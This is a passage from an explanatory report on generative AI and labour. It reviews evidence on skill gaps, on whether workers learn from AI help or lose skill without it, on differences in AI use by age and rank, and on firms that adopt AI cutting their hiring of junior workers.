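Most trials summarize each worker's earlier performance in one number and compare the gains of workers above and below the middle. This can't separate the mechanisms, because several of them would produce the same result. Benzell and Myers want experimenters to measure each worker's skill at each task and how well the AI does the same tasks by itself. Trials would also need to record workers' confidence in their own answers, their effort, and which tasks they handed over. Measuring people on one set of problems and testing the AI on another, as Caplin and colleagues do, would keep luck from distorting the comparison.

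Even with all these measurements, researchers would still have to vary the tool itself at random, because workers would choose how to use it. The table lists one possible test for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What to vary at random | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading the best methods | Whether the assistant has learned from top workers' records or is a general chatbot | Weaker workers gain more from the assistant that learned from top workers |
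| Filling in a missing skill | Which task the AI does | Each worker gains most when the AI does his or her weaker task |
| Judging and checking | Whether each answer comes with an accurate estimate of its reliability | The estimates help most those who were worst at spotting errors |
| Skill at using the tool | Whether workers get practice in giving instructions | Practice raises the gains of people who had written poor instructions |
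| Disrupting routines | Whether suggestions appear automatically or only on request | Experts stop losing when they can ask for suggestions |

The August 2026 trial at an Indian technology firm measured several skills separately and varied which AI models people could use. Its results can therefore show whether a gap that narrows with a weaker AI model widens again with stronger ones, as it might under Benzell and Myers's model.

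## Do workers learn from AI help, or lose the gain when the tool is gone?

Nearly all of these experiments measured people's work while they had the tool, but over a career it also matters what they learn. Suppose a new support agent resolves 2 cases an hour and would reach 3 after two years of practice. An assistant lifts the agent to 2.6 in the first week. If the agent keeps learning, the assistant adds to what experience would have brought anyway. But if the assistant does the thinking that used to teach agents the job, the agent may still resolve only 2.6 cases an hour two years later, and fewer without the assistant. Any newcomer with the same tool could then do the job just as well, which would make it harder for the agent to get a raise.

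### Evidence that people keep some of the gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an AI assistant that sometimes broke down, which let them see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. If they had only been passing on its replies, they should have returned to their old speed. The gain was larger for agents who had used the assistant longer and followed its suggestions more closely, though this may be because quick learners were more likely to follow the suggestions.

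At the end of the Argentine experiment, all participants answered questions without the assistant, explaining what had caused the business's problem and recalling details of the task. Among people who had never had the assistant, the more educated group scored 0.300 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. Earlier access to AI raised the less educated group's score by 0.171 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.071, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The education gap among people with earlier access was 0.200, but the narrowing from 0.300 could also be due to chance.

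So nobody did worse for having used AI, and the less educated kept a small part of their gain. This is weak evidence of learning, because the questions came straight after the task and were about the same problem, so people who had read a good answer could repeat it. The gain also appeared only in the open-ended question, not in the multiple-choice ones. For these reasons, Cruces and colleagues call it "carry over" rather than learning.

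Four professors at the University of Minnesota ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The students had to combine legal materials, apply the rules and revise their analysis. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, reports in the podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it. He is more worried about using AI to revise.

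### Evidence that the gain disappears

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave Boston Consulting Group consultants work that the firm would normally give to data scientists. Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks, in coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers picked tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Before the tasks, one randomly chosen group had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, and the other had 20 minutes with public resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

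The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Members who already knew some coding matched the firm's data scientists on coding and statistics. When both groups then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the group that had used it did no better than the other. They were also more overconfident about what ChatGPT could do, and worse at guessing which problems it would get right.

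This result is less gloomy than it sounds, because the ChatGPT users produced much better work than the other group and showed no sign of having learned less. The other group had spent the same hours on the same problems with ordinary resources. A few hours is also little time to learn statistics. A bigger concern is that only 487 of the 986 consultants in the trial submitted work for scoring (the abstract gives the sample as 573), and people who gave up may differ from those who carried on.

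Shen and Tamkin (2026) did find a loss in learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks only slightly sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The loss also occurs outside programming. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once they lost it, they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who use AI come to expect instant answers and get less used to being stuck. If that is right, the damage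 could spread beyond the task at hand, because people learn most things by sticking with hard problems.

Experienced workers can lose skill too. A study reported in Scientific American looked at Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they got an AI system that flags precancerous growths, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in about 22% of the examinations they did without the system. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

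### Google's trial with patent lawyers

The longest randomised test lasted three months. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave 90 of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an unreleased Google writing assistant called InFlow. The other 43 kept their usual legal software. The trial ran from May 2025 to February 2026, and the assistant switched to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model during that time, according to a Korean-language summary by Park (2026).

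After 10 days and again after 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictitious invention. Attorneys at another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with the AI assistant scored 0.34 standard deviations higher at 10 days and 0.38 higher at 90. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained most, which is the familiar pattern.

Then everyone corrected a flawed draft without AI. Patent lawyers do this for one another, checking for mistakes such as a stray "must" or "essential" that needlessly narrows what the patent protects. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Juniors showed no average gain. Autor and Rodchenko write in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* that more of the juniors' scores were strong and more were weak. Autor calls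 AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

The finding about juniors rests on only 24 people who took the test without AI, 17 who had used the assistant and seven who had not. With groups that small, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations (√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45), as large as the seniors' gain. The trial therefore can't show whether juniors learned nothing or as much as the seniors. The result for seniors is more reliable because 67 of them took the test, but it is still imprecise.

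The test may also have favoured seniors. Lawyers with an AI assistant spend less time drafting and more time checking, so three months with one is good practice for correcting a flawed draft, provided they can already recognise a flaw. Nobody tested whether the juniors had become better at drafting alone. Google also has an interest in the outcome. Lichtenberg reports that it ran and paid for the trial and employs six of the seven authors, and that the law firms do patent work for it.

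### Does it depend on how people use AI?

Much of the disagreement goes away when researchers separate people who hand the problem to the AI from people who keep working on it. Cruces and colleagues grouped the Argentines who had the assistant by how much of the task they asked it to help with, and by whether they spent more or less time on the task than the median person. The table compares heavy users' scores with those of people below the median on both measures.

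| Heavy users of the assistant | Score on the task, with AI | Score on the follow-up, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more time than the median | +1.88 SD | +0.73 SD |
| Spent less time than the median | +1.97 SD | +0.07 SD |

The two groups' submitted work was indistinguishable, but the people who had taken their time did far better on the follow-up, without the assistant. People who spent a long time on the task but used the assistant little also did well, so effort seems to matter more than the amount of AI help. But participants chose how long to spend, and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory. Those who spent longer may have been more conscientious or more interested, and would have remembered more anyway.

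Shen and Tamkin's recordings fit this account. They identified six ways in which programmers used the assistant. In three of them, programmers kept thinking about the problem and learned most of what they would have learned without AI. Those who delegated the coding learned least. It is less clear how much the engaged programmers lost, but Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, read the results as showing that even they learned less than the group without AI.

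The same split appears over a longer period among people who program for sport. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that does not stop people using AI, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to teams for two elite competitions. Those competitions ban AI, so they select people who have learned something, however they practised. The study is observational, so it can't show that AI slowed anyone down.

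How often people repeat a task may also affect whether they learn from AI help. A support agent sees similar complaints hundreds of times and has to adapt each suggestion to the customer. Participants in the short experiments met each problem once and had little reason to remember the answer. This may be why the support agents kept their speed during outages while Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less, though no experiment has varied repetition alone.

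The evidence does not show that AI is already making the workforce less skilled, because nobody has yet measured learning across a large number of ordinary jobs. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' records cover millions of people but show only their output, while the controlled studies measure learning on a small scale.

### When managers and workers want different things

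If delegation erodes skill, why would anyone allow it? Caosun and Aral show that it can be a rational choice. In the simplest version of their model, AI helps novices and experts equally, and output at any moment is:

output = skill + (a × u) − u²

Here *u* is the share of work done with AI and *a* is the strength of the tool. The last term reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first. Work done with AI gives no practice, so skill gradually settles at the worker's full potential multiplied by (1 − *u*), which is half that potential for an analyst who relies on AI for half the work.

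Whoever sets *u* weighs the immediate gain against the later loss, and an impatient person sets it higher. Suppose the worker starts at full skill, which is 1, *a* is 1, and skill moves 30% of the way towards its new level each year. The table compares a decision-maker who discounts next year's output by 10% with one who discounts it by 45%, as a manager might if their bonus depends on this quarter's results.

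| | Discounts at 10% | Discounts at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12.5% | 30% |
| Output at first, compared with no AI | +11% | +21% |
| Output in the long run | −1.6% | −9% |
| Value of all output to a worker who discounts at 10% | +1.6% | −1.5% |

The patient decision-maker also ends up with a less productive worker, but the early gains make up for it. Under the impatient manager, the worker would have been better off without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. It is worse if other employers would also have valued the worker's skill, because the manager ignores that value. A strong enough tool (*a* above 1.25 for the patient decision-maker) removes the long-run loss.

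In Aouad and colleagues' model, workers' skills can diverge when AI replaces skill more than it rewards it. Experienced workers reach their full potential, while novices, who gain more from handing work over, lose their skill entirely. This result depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from work they do with AI. The outages suggest that support agents did learn from it, so this loss of skill is more likely in jobs where people accept finished answers than in those where they have to adapt them.

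### Who will pay to train beginners?

The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo start from the way experts have traditionally been paid for teaching. A trained lawyer or programmer can take most of what they know to another employer, so a firm that pays for the training may never get its money back. Trainees should therefore pay for it themselves, but few have the money. Instead, they do routine tasks for less than the work is worth, and the expert passes on knowledge gradually so that trainees have a reason to stay.

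AI weakens this arrangement by doing the routine tasks. Suppose a trainee does work worth $60,000 a year, earns $45,000, and takes up $15,000 of a senior colleague's time. The firm breaks even. If AI cuts the value of the trainee's work to $40,000, the firm breaks even only at a salary of $25,000. Few people can live on that, so the firm stops taking trainees, even though the training would have been worth the cost over a whole career.

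The argument fails if AI makes a trainee's work more valuable, as it did for new support agents, because the trainee can then offer more in return for teaching. It is also weaker where trainees can borrow or pay fees, or where the training is useful only at one firm. If AI makes experts much more productive, trainees may accept a longer or worse-paid apprenticeship because becoming an expert is more attractive. Finally, AI might lower the cost of teaching by saving seniors time. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, 12 of 13 accounts of junior programmers' work describe AI answering the basic questions that used to go to senior colleagues, who still get the questions about business rules and design. However, most of those interviewed thought they learned less deeply this way.

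Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, a paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, ask what happens to whole generations of trainees. In their model, each firm has a fixed number of tasks, and a senior can do more of them than a junior. Every year some juniors learn enough to become seniors, and some people of both ranks leave. In the long run, newly qualified juniors have to replace departing seniors, which fixes the shape of the firm:

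juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ (share of juniors who stay × share of juniors who qualify)

Suppose a firm has 100 tasks, and each junior does one and each senior does two. Each year 10% of seniors leave, 80% of juniors stay, and 6.25% of the juniors who stay qualify as seniors. The firm needs two juniors for every senior to replace the seniors who leave, so it employs 25 seniors and 50 juniors. Then AI lets each senior do three tasks.

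| | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 | 50 | 2.0 |
| When AI arrives | 25 | 25 | 1.0 |
| After one year | 23.8 | 28.8 | 1.2 |
| After five years | 21.2 | 36.4 | 1.7 |
| In the long run | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |

Existing seniors can now do more, so the firm halves its junior staff. Junior jobs come back as seniors leave and too few juniors have trained to replace them. Productivity does not appear in the formula for the long-run mix of juniors and seniors, so the old mix eventually returns. That does not help people who were looking for a first job while the firm was cutting junior staff, whom Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort". A large enough shock makes firms swing between having too few juniors and too many.

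In the basic model, firms can hire seniors from one another, so a firm that trains juniors gains no advantage from it later. If experience is worth more at the firm where a worker gained it, firms promote from within, and a firm that freezes hiring lowers its own future value. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, made the same point when he asked what would happen in ten years if nobody had learned anything.

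The firm's old ratio of juniors to seniors does not return if AI changes how fast juniors learn. If 25% of juniors qualified each year instead of 6.25%, the firm would permanently need only one junior for every two seniors. Friebel and colleagues consider only faster learning, but the same formula gives four juniors per senior if juniors delegate so much to AI that they learn at half the speed. Firms would then need to hire more beginners than before to end up with the same number of experts.

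The freeze depends on demand. If cheaper work brought the firm in the example 25 more tasks, it would keep all 50 juniors from the start. The recovery depends on AI improving once and then stopping. If each new model lets seniors do more before a shortage of seniors appears, firms can keep postponing junior hiring, and if AI can eventually do the seniors' work too, they may never need to resume it.

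## Does age matter apart from experience?

Junior employees are usually young, but not always, and most experiments on AI can't separate the effects of age and experience. The two customer-support studies sorted agents by past performance or tenure, so neither shows how a 50-year-old newcomer compares with a 22-year-old one. The Argentine experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* recruited only people aged 25 to 45, and the debaters in Spain and the students in Texas were mostly undergraduates. Hardly anybody near retirement took part in these three studies.

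Comparing workers by age can show an age effect when the gains depend only on experience. Suppose an accounts department employs a 24-year-old trainee, a 45-year-old who spent 20 years as a nurse and joined last year in the same junior post, and another 45-year-old who joined 20 years ago. Suppose also that an AI tool raises output by 30% for anyone new to the work and by 5% for anyone who knows it well, whatever their age.

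| | Age | Years in the job | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 24 | 1 | 30% |
| Career changer | 45 | 1 | 30% |
| Veteran | 45 | 20 | 5% |

Sorting these people by tenure correctly shows gains of 30% for new workers and 5% for experienced ones. Sorting them by age shows 30% for the young and an average of 17.5% for the middle-aged, which could wrongly suggest that age cuts the gain by almost half. Comparing the trainee with the career changer shows the effect of age, and comparing the career changer with the veteran shows the effect of experience.

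*Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) describes a man named Walinski, who joined the American home improvement chain after decades in the car business and uses AI on his phone about once an hour. O'Brien and Sanders report that Home Depot neither asked him to use it nor tried to stop him. A researcher who recorded only that he was old, that he was new to the company, or that he used AI heavily without being asked would misjudge him.

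### Who uses AI at work?

In the United States, the youngest workers are not the heaviest users of AI. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* gives these shares of workers using AI in each age group, from a 2025 household survey.

| Age | Used generative AI at work in the past month | Say their employer encourages it | Say AI will improve their career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 16% | 19% |
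| 30–44 | 31% | 24% | 24% |
| 45–59 | 28% | 20% | 21% |
| 60 and over | 13% | 11% | 12% |

Time savings followed a similar pattern in the summer of 2026. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) asked 20,275 American workers how much time AI saved them. The share who saved at least an hour a week was 39% among those aged 25 to 44, 28% among those aged 45 to 64 and 25% among those aged 18 to 24. The respondents came from online panels rather than a random sample, so the ranking of the age groups is more reliable than the exact shares.

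Broader age groups can hide this peak. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 34% of workers aged 18 to 49 had used AI for writing at work by March 2026, compared with 29% of those aged 50 and over. Among people who used AI at work, 26% of the younger group and 20% of the older had used it every day in the previous week. Use appears simply to fall with age here because the younger group combines people in their twenties with the heavier users in their thirties and forties.

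In Suh and Oh's Korean survey, people in their twenties were much more likely than those in their fifties to have adopted generative AI, which seems to contradict the American surveys. Korea may be different, but the Korean figure also holds other characteristics constant, and the Federal Reserve's does not. Young Americans may more often work in shops and restaurants, where AI is less useful. The invented figures below show how this difference in jobs could reverse the result.

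| | Under 30 | Aged 45–59 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who work in offices | 30% | 70% |
| Office workers who use AI | 45% | 38% |
| Other workers who use AI | 9% | 5% |
| All workers who use AI | 20% | 28% |

In this example, young workers are more likely to use AI in both kinds of job but less likely to use it overall. The Federal Reserve's real figures offer some support for this explanation. Every age group has between 1.2 and 1.4 users for each worker whose employer encourages AI, so the age groups with more users are also those with more workers whose employers encourage it. Jobs can't explain everything, though. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of workers use generative AI within most American occupations, so people doing very similar work differ a great deal in whether they use it.

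### Rank, access and benefit

Differences by rank are larger and more consistent than differences by age. The polling company Gallup counts people as frequent users if they use AI at work at least a few times a week. The table combines Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* with earlier 2026 Gallup figures published in Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026).

| | Frequent users, all employers, spring 2026 | Frequent users where the employer provides AI, early 2026 |
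|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 51% | 67% |
| Managers | 36% | 52% |
| Staff who manage nobody | 26% | 46% |

Unequal access seems to explain only a small part of the gap, which narrows from 25 points to 21 among people whose employer provides AI. The second column probably understates the gap, because it leaves out people who don't know that their employer has AI. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup found that 26% of staff who manage nobody did not know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders.

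Access to AI is also more common than frequent use in the workforce as a whole. By August 2026, 49% of American employees said that their employer had brought in AI, but only 32% used it a few times a week or more, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Others, like Walinski, use AI that their employer hasn't arranged.

Leaders were also more likely to report large gains. In Gallup's figures, 21% said that AI had had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of staff who manage nobody. Such reports are weak evidence of a real gain, since METR's programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Leaders may also have more to gain, because they spend more of the day reading and writing at a desk. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments hold tasks fixed, so they reveal little about inequality between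 juniors and seniors, who usually do different tasks. Even if a trial found that AI helps juniors most at drafting letters, seniors could gain more in a real firm if they write most of the letters.

The American Job Quality Study, a survey of more than 17,000 workers, suggests that AI has mainly reached people who already had good jobs. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly and 54% had never used it at work. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) reports that 52% of weekly users had a "quality job", with fair pay, a say in decisions and a chance to advance, compared with 32% of those who never used AI. AI could have improved some of these jobs, but a more likely explanation is that better jobs involve the kind of work AI can do. More than 11,000 people answered the survey in both of its first two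 years, so researchers could check whether the AI use or the good job came first.

Years of experience seem to matter less for AI use than rank does. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025), which tests a standard theory of why people adopt technology on 2,257 employees, reports a clear link between rank and AI use but no clear link between years of experience and AI use. Even the link with rank was weak. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), rank scored 0.106 and experience 0.060.

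### When people of different ages get the same tool

Surveys can't show whether a 55-year-old would gain as much as a 30-year-old from the same tool, and few experiments report their results by age. The most useful one is *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023), which ran in Britain from 19 to 28 July 2023. The researchers recruited 1,041 working-age people through the polling company YouGov, encouraged a randomly chosen 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

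Everyone did three short tasks. They improved a rude, badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judged which of two essays on universal basic income was more persuasive, and answered questions on a difficult text from a law school entrance test. GPT-4 marked the answers from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers each marked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other.

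Every age group did better with ChatGPT on all three tasks, but the young gained most. Without ChatGPT, people aged 35 or under did about as well as people over 50, or slightly better. With it, they scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than the over-50s, depending on the task. The extra gain for the young was significant at the 5% level for the law school text and at the 10% level for the email, but was not significant for the essays. ChatGPT saved people of all ages a similar amount of time. The results did not change after adjusting for whether people had a degree, so the young did not gain more just because more of them had been to university.

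The design comes closer to isolating age than the workplace trials do. None of the tasks belonged to a particular occupation, so a veteran had no special advantage over a newcomer. Haslberger and colleagues also registered their prediction in advance that older people would gain less, so they are less likely to have picked the result out of many comparisons.

It is harder to say why the older group gained less. The experiment measured the effect of access to ChatGPT, and some people given access may not have used it. Suppose ChatGPT adds 1.6 points to the score of anyone who uses it, and 95% of the young use it but only 65% of the over-50s. The average gains would be 1.52 and 1.04 points, a difference of about half a point, even though the tool helps every user equally. Haslberger and colleagues concluded that older people seemed hesitant to use AI even when encouraged, which supports this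 explanation. If it is right, the remedy is to get older people to use the tool, and they may not need extra help using it well.

The researchers recruited only people who already had a ChatGPT account, 5,350 of the 34,211 YouGov asked. People over 50 who had an account in the spring of 2023 were probably keener on technology than most of their peers, so Haslberger and colleagues think their experiment understated the age gap. But ChatGPT had then been public for less than eight months, and older people have since had three more years to get used to it. By 2025, Americans aged 45 to 59 used generative AI at work almost as much as those aged 30 to 44. The experiment also can't separate the effect of ageing from that of belonging to a generation, and people who were 30 in 2023 may still be at ease with AI when they are 55.

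### Are older workers better or worse placed to gain?

One argument for older workers is that they have built up judgement and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down), which AI can't easily supply. AARP, an American advocacy group for older people, supports this view with a study by the Urban Institute, a think tank. Researchers there interviewed business leaders, AI experts and workplace trainers, and concluded that firms will need skills such as creative problem solving to profit from AI. The interviews show only what these people expect, as the researchers did not measure how much older workers produced.

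In Google's trial, senior patent lawyers improved at correcting drafts and juniors on average did not. But that trial grouped lawyers by experience rather than age, and the study that found larger gains for veterans on GitHub also grouped people by experience. A 45-year-old who has just retrained as a patent lawyer has no store of patent knowledge. That person may still be better than a 25-year-old at handling clients or noticing when advice sounds wrong, but none of these studies tested this.

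Pay data from Colombia seem to support the argument more directly. *Augmented Human Capital* (2026) uses data on about 71,000 workers to estimate the extra pay that goes with skills AI can enhance, in places where AI is in use. The estimate is close to zero for workers aged 18 to 30, 0.020 for ages 31 to 45 and 0.072 for ages 46 to 65. The paper attributes this pattern to AI amplifying what people already know. It cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues in support, although they found that newcomers gained most.

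These estimates are correlations. The same method gives 0.608 for health care, more than eight times the figure for the oldest group, which suggests that the measure picks up other things that raise pay in hospitals and clinics. Other factors could also explain the age pattern.

The main argument that age itself matters is that older workers have less time to recoup the cost of training. Suppose retraining for a new occupation costs $6,000 in fees and lost earnings and raises pay by $1,000 a year. Leaving interest aside, it takes six years to pay off. A 30-year-old who works until 65 comes out $29,000 ahead, while a 62-year-old who retires at the same age loses $3,000. A short course on using a chatbot might cost $300. If it raised pay by only $200 a year, it would pay off in 18 months, so even the 62-year-old would gain from it. The argument therefore applies much more to changing occupation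 than to learning a tool.

It also assumes that new skills last. If tools change so fast that the $6,000 skill is worth nothing after four years, the 30-year-old loses $2,000 too, and age matters much less.

There is good evidence that older workers find it harder to move to new work. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025) reports that they recover less well from losing a job and change occupation or industry less often. O'Brien and Sanders cite an estimate that 6.1 million Americans have jobs highly exposed to AI and are poorly placed to adapt, and these workers tend to be older. A short remaining career is one possible reason, but employers may also turn older applicants away. In a survey by Generation, an employment charity, 90% of American hiring managers said they were likely to consider candidates under 35 for jobs involving AI, and 32% said so of candidates over 60.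 In Europe the figures were 86% and 33%.

So far, older workers as a group have not suffered the feared job losses. In occupations highly exposed to AI, American employment has fallen among people in their early twenties and grown among those aged 30 and over, according to Generations, a journal on ageing. Older workers' difficulty moving to other work will matter more if their jobs start to disappear.

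Some older workers also don't want to learn to use AI. HR Dive reports that among Americans over 45 in Generation's survey who did not use AI at work, about a quarter wanted to learn, another quarter were neutral or unsure, and a third were not interested. Using AI regularly may make older workers more optimistic about it. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found in 2025 that optimism about AI fell with age, but much less among daily users. This doesn't prove that regular use increases optimism, because optimists are also more likely to become daily users.

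Training workers of different ages could show whether age matters apart from experience. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026), which analysed a survey from November 2025, found that many employers provide neither AI tools nor training in them. Among AI users in Lazer and colleagues' survey, 83% of those whose employer had formally trained them saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of the rest. But employers may choose to train the people with the most to gain. A better test would offer the same course to randomly chosen newcomers in their twenties and fifties who do the same job, then record who took it, who kept using the tool and whose work improved.

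## Are firms hiring fewer junior workers because of AI?

Young people can gain from using AI at work only if firms hire them. Most experiments have found that AI helps weaker and less experienced workers most, but American firms that adopted AI have cut back on hiring juniors. Both findings can be true, because a firm whose juniors produce more may need fewer of them. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the cut. Remote work spread, interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended within about three years of ChatGPT's release, and any of these could also have reduced junior hiring.

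### How can a tool that helps juniors reduce demand for them?

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, model three effects of AI on junior workers. Technological change is seniority-biased when it lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. In the model, a firm's tasks run from simple to complex, and juniors do the simpler ones. AI does some of the simplest tasks by itself (displacement) and helps juniors finish the rest of theirs faster (productivity). Because AI helps juniors more than seniors, juniors also take over some work that seniors used to do (reallocation).

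Suppose a firm's juniors produce 1,000 units of work in 1,000 hours. The table adds the three forces one at a time.

| | Units done by juniors | Units per hour | Junior hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| AI takes over 200 units (displacement) | 800 | 1.00 | 800 |
| Juniors work 25% faster (productivity) | 800 | 1.25 | 640 |
| 100 units move from seniors to juniors (reallocation) | 900 | 1.25 | 720 |

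The firm now needs 28% fewer junior hours. If lower costs let it sell more, it will need more of everyone's time, but output would have to grow by 39% (1,000 ÷ 720 = 1.39) to bring junior hours back to 1,000. A trial on the 800 remaining units would show a 25% gain for juniors but could not detect the 280 lost hours.

The example assumes that the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Hosseini and Lichtinger's general formula allows for firms that can swap one task for another:

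junior hours on a remaining task, after ÷ before = c^σ × (1 + g)^(σ − 1)

Here *g* is the juniors' productivity gain, *c* is the firm's new cost per unit of output as a fraction of the old one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *g* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.9, the 800 hours fall to 640 when σ is 0, as in the table. They fall to 720 when σ is 1 and rise to 810 when σ is 2. So when AI makes juniors faster, a firm uses more of their time only if the firm can easily replace other work with the kind juniors do.

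In the model, a firm with constant output needs fewer senior hours too, because juniors take over some of the seniors' tasks and seniors do the rest faster. If senior employment grows after a firm adopts AI, something outside the model must explain it, such as rising sales.

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for these forces by having a language model list the tasks in 355,013 job adverts from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, firms that adopted AI dropped tasks AI could do from their junior adverts more than other firms did, but not from their senior adverts. The result for juniors alone is significant only at the 10% level. The study found no sign of senior tasks moving into junior jobs, the only one of the three forces that always helps juniors. Without it, the firm in the example would need 640 junior hours, and its output would have to grow by 56% to keep junior hours from falling.

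### What happened at firms that adopted AI?

Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn résumés to follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to early 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job integrating generative AI into its work. The 10,433 adopters made up fewer than 4% of the firms but accounted for 16% of the jobs.

Until the end of 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. Six quarters later, it had fallen by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment grew faster at adopters than elsewhere, as it had since 2015. The junior losses came mainly in the occupations most exposed to AI, where it could do or speed up the largest share of tasks.

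Most of the fall in junior employment came from slower hiring. Each quarter, adopters hired about four fewer juniors than they otherwise would have, and about one fewer junior left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% drop in hiring, but they divide by 5.06 hires a quarter, which appears to be the average for all firms. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms and hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop is probably nearer 25%. The smaller figure also fits the employment data, since a net loss of three juniors a quarter comes to 18 after six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

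The number of juniors at these firms began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and before most of the firms had advertised for AI staff. This timing doesn't fit well with the theory that AI took over the juniors' work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, because a hiring freeze costs less than later layoffs. They could not test this directly. If managers expected too much of AI, some of the jobs may come back.

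Hosseini and Lichtinger found a more plausible sequence when they aligned firms by the date of their first AI advert. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advert and was 8% lower after eight quarters. Before the advert, adopters and other firms did not differ significantly. An event that hit every firm at once, such as a rise in interest rates, would not easily produce this pattern.

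Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, extended the comparison to 41 countries. Their model separates AI's effect on a firm's overall productivity from changes in the tasks each type of worker does. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), they used 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records from January 2021 to March 2026. At firms that adopted AI, senior employment rose 6.7% over five years and junior employment fell 3%. The junior share of staff fell 1.9 percentage points, and juniors lost somewhat more in richer and more digitised economies.

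These firms added more jobs overall than firms without AI. In the worked example, growth could save junior jobs, but here the extra jobs went to seniors. Growth may also lead firms to adopt AI, since an expanding firm has more money to spend on new technology. That would make AI look better for seniors than it is, but it would not explain why the same firms employed fewer juniors.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), by three economists at Denmark's central bank, tries to get round such differences by comparing each firm with its own earlier growth. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at other firms. The adopters had hired less rather than laid people off. Employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. These figures cover all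 staff, not just juniors. The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which employ too few people to affect Danish employment as a whole. It is unclear why the adopters that cut back were small in Denmark but mostly large in America.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

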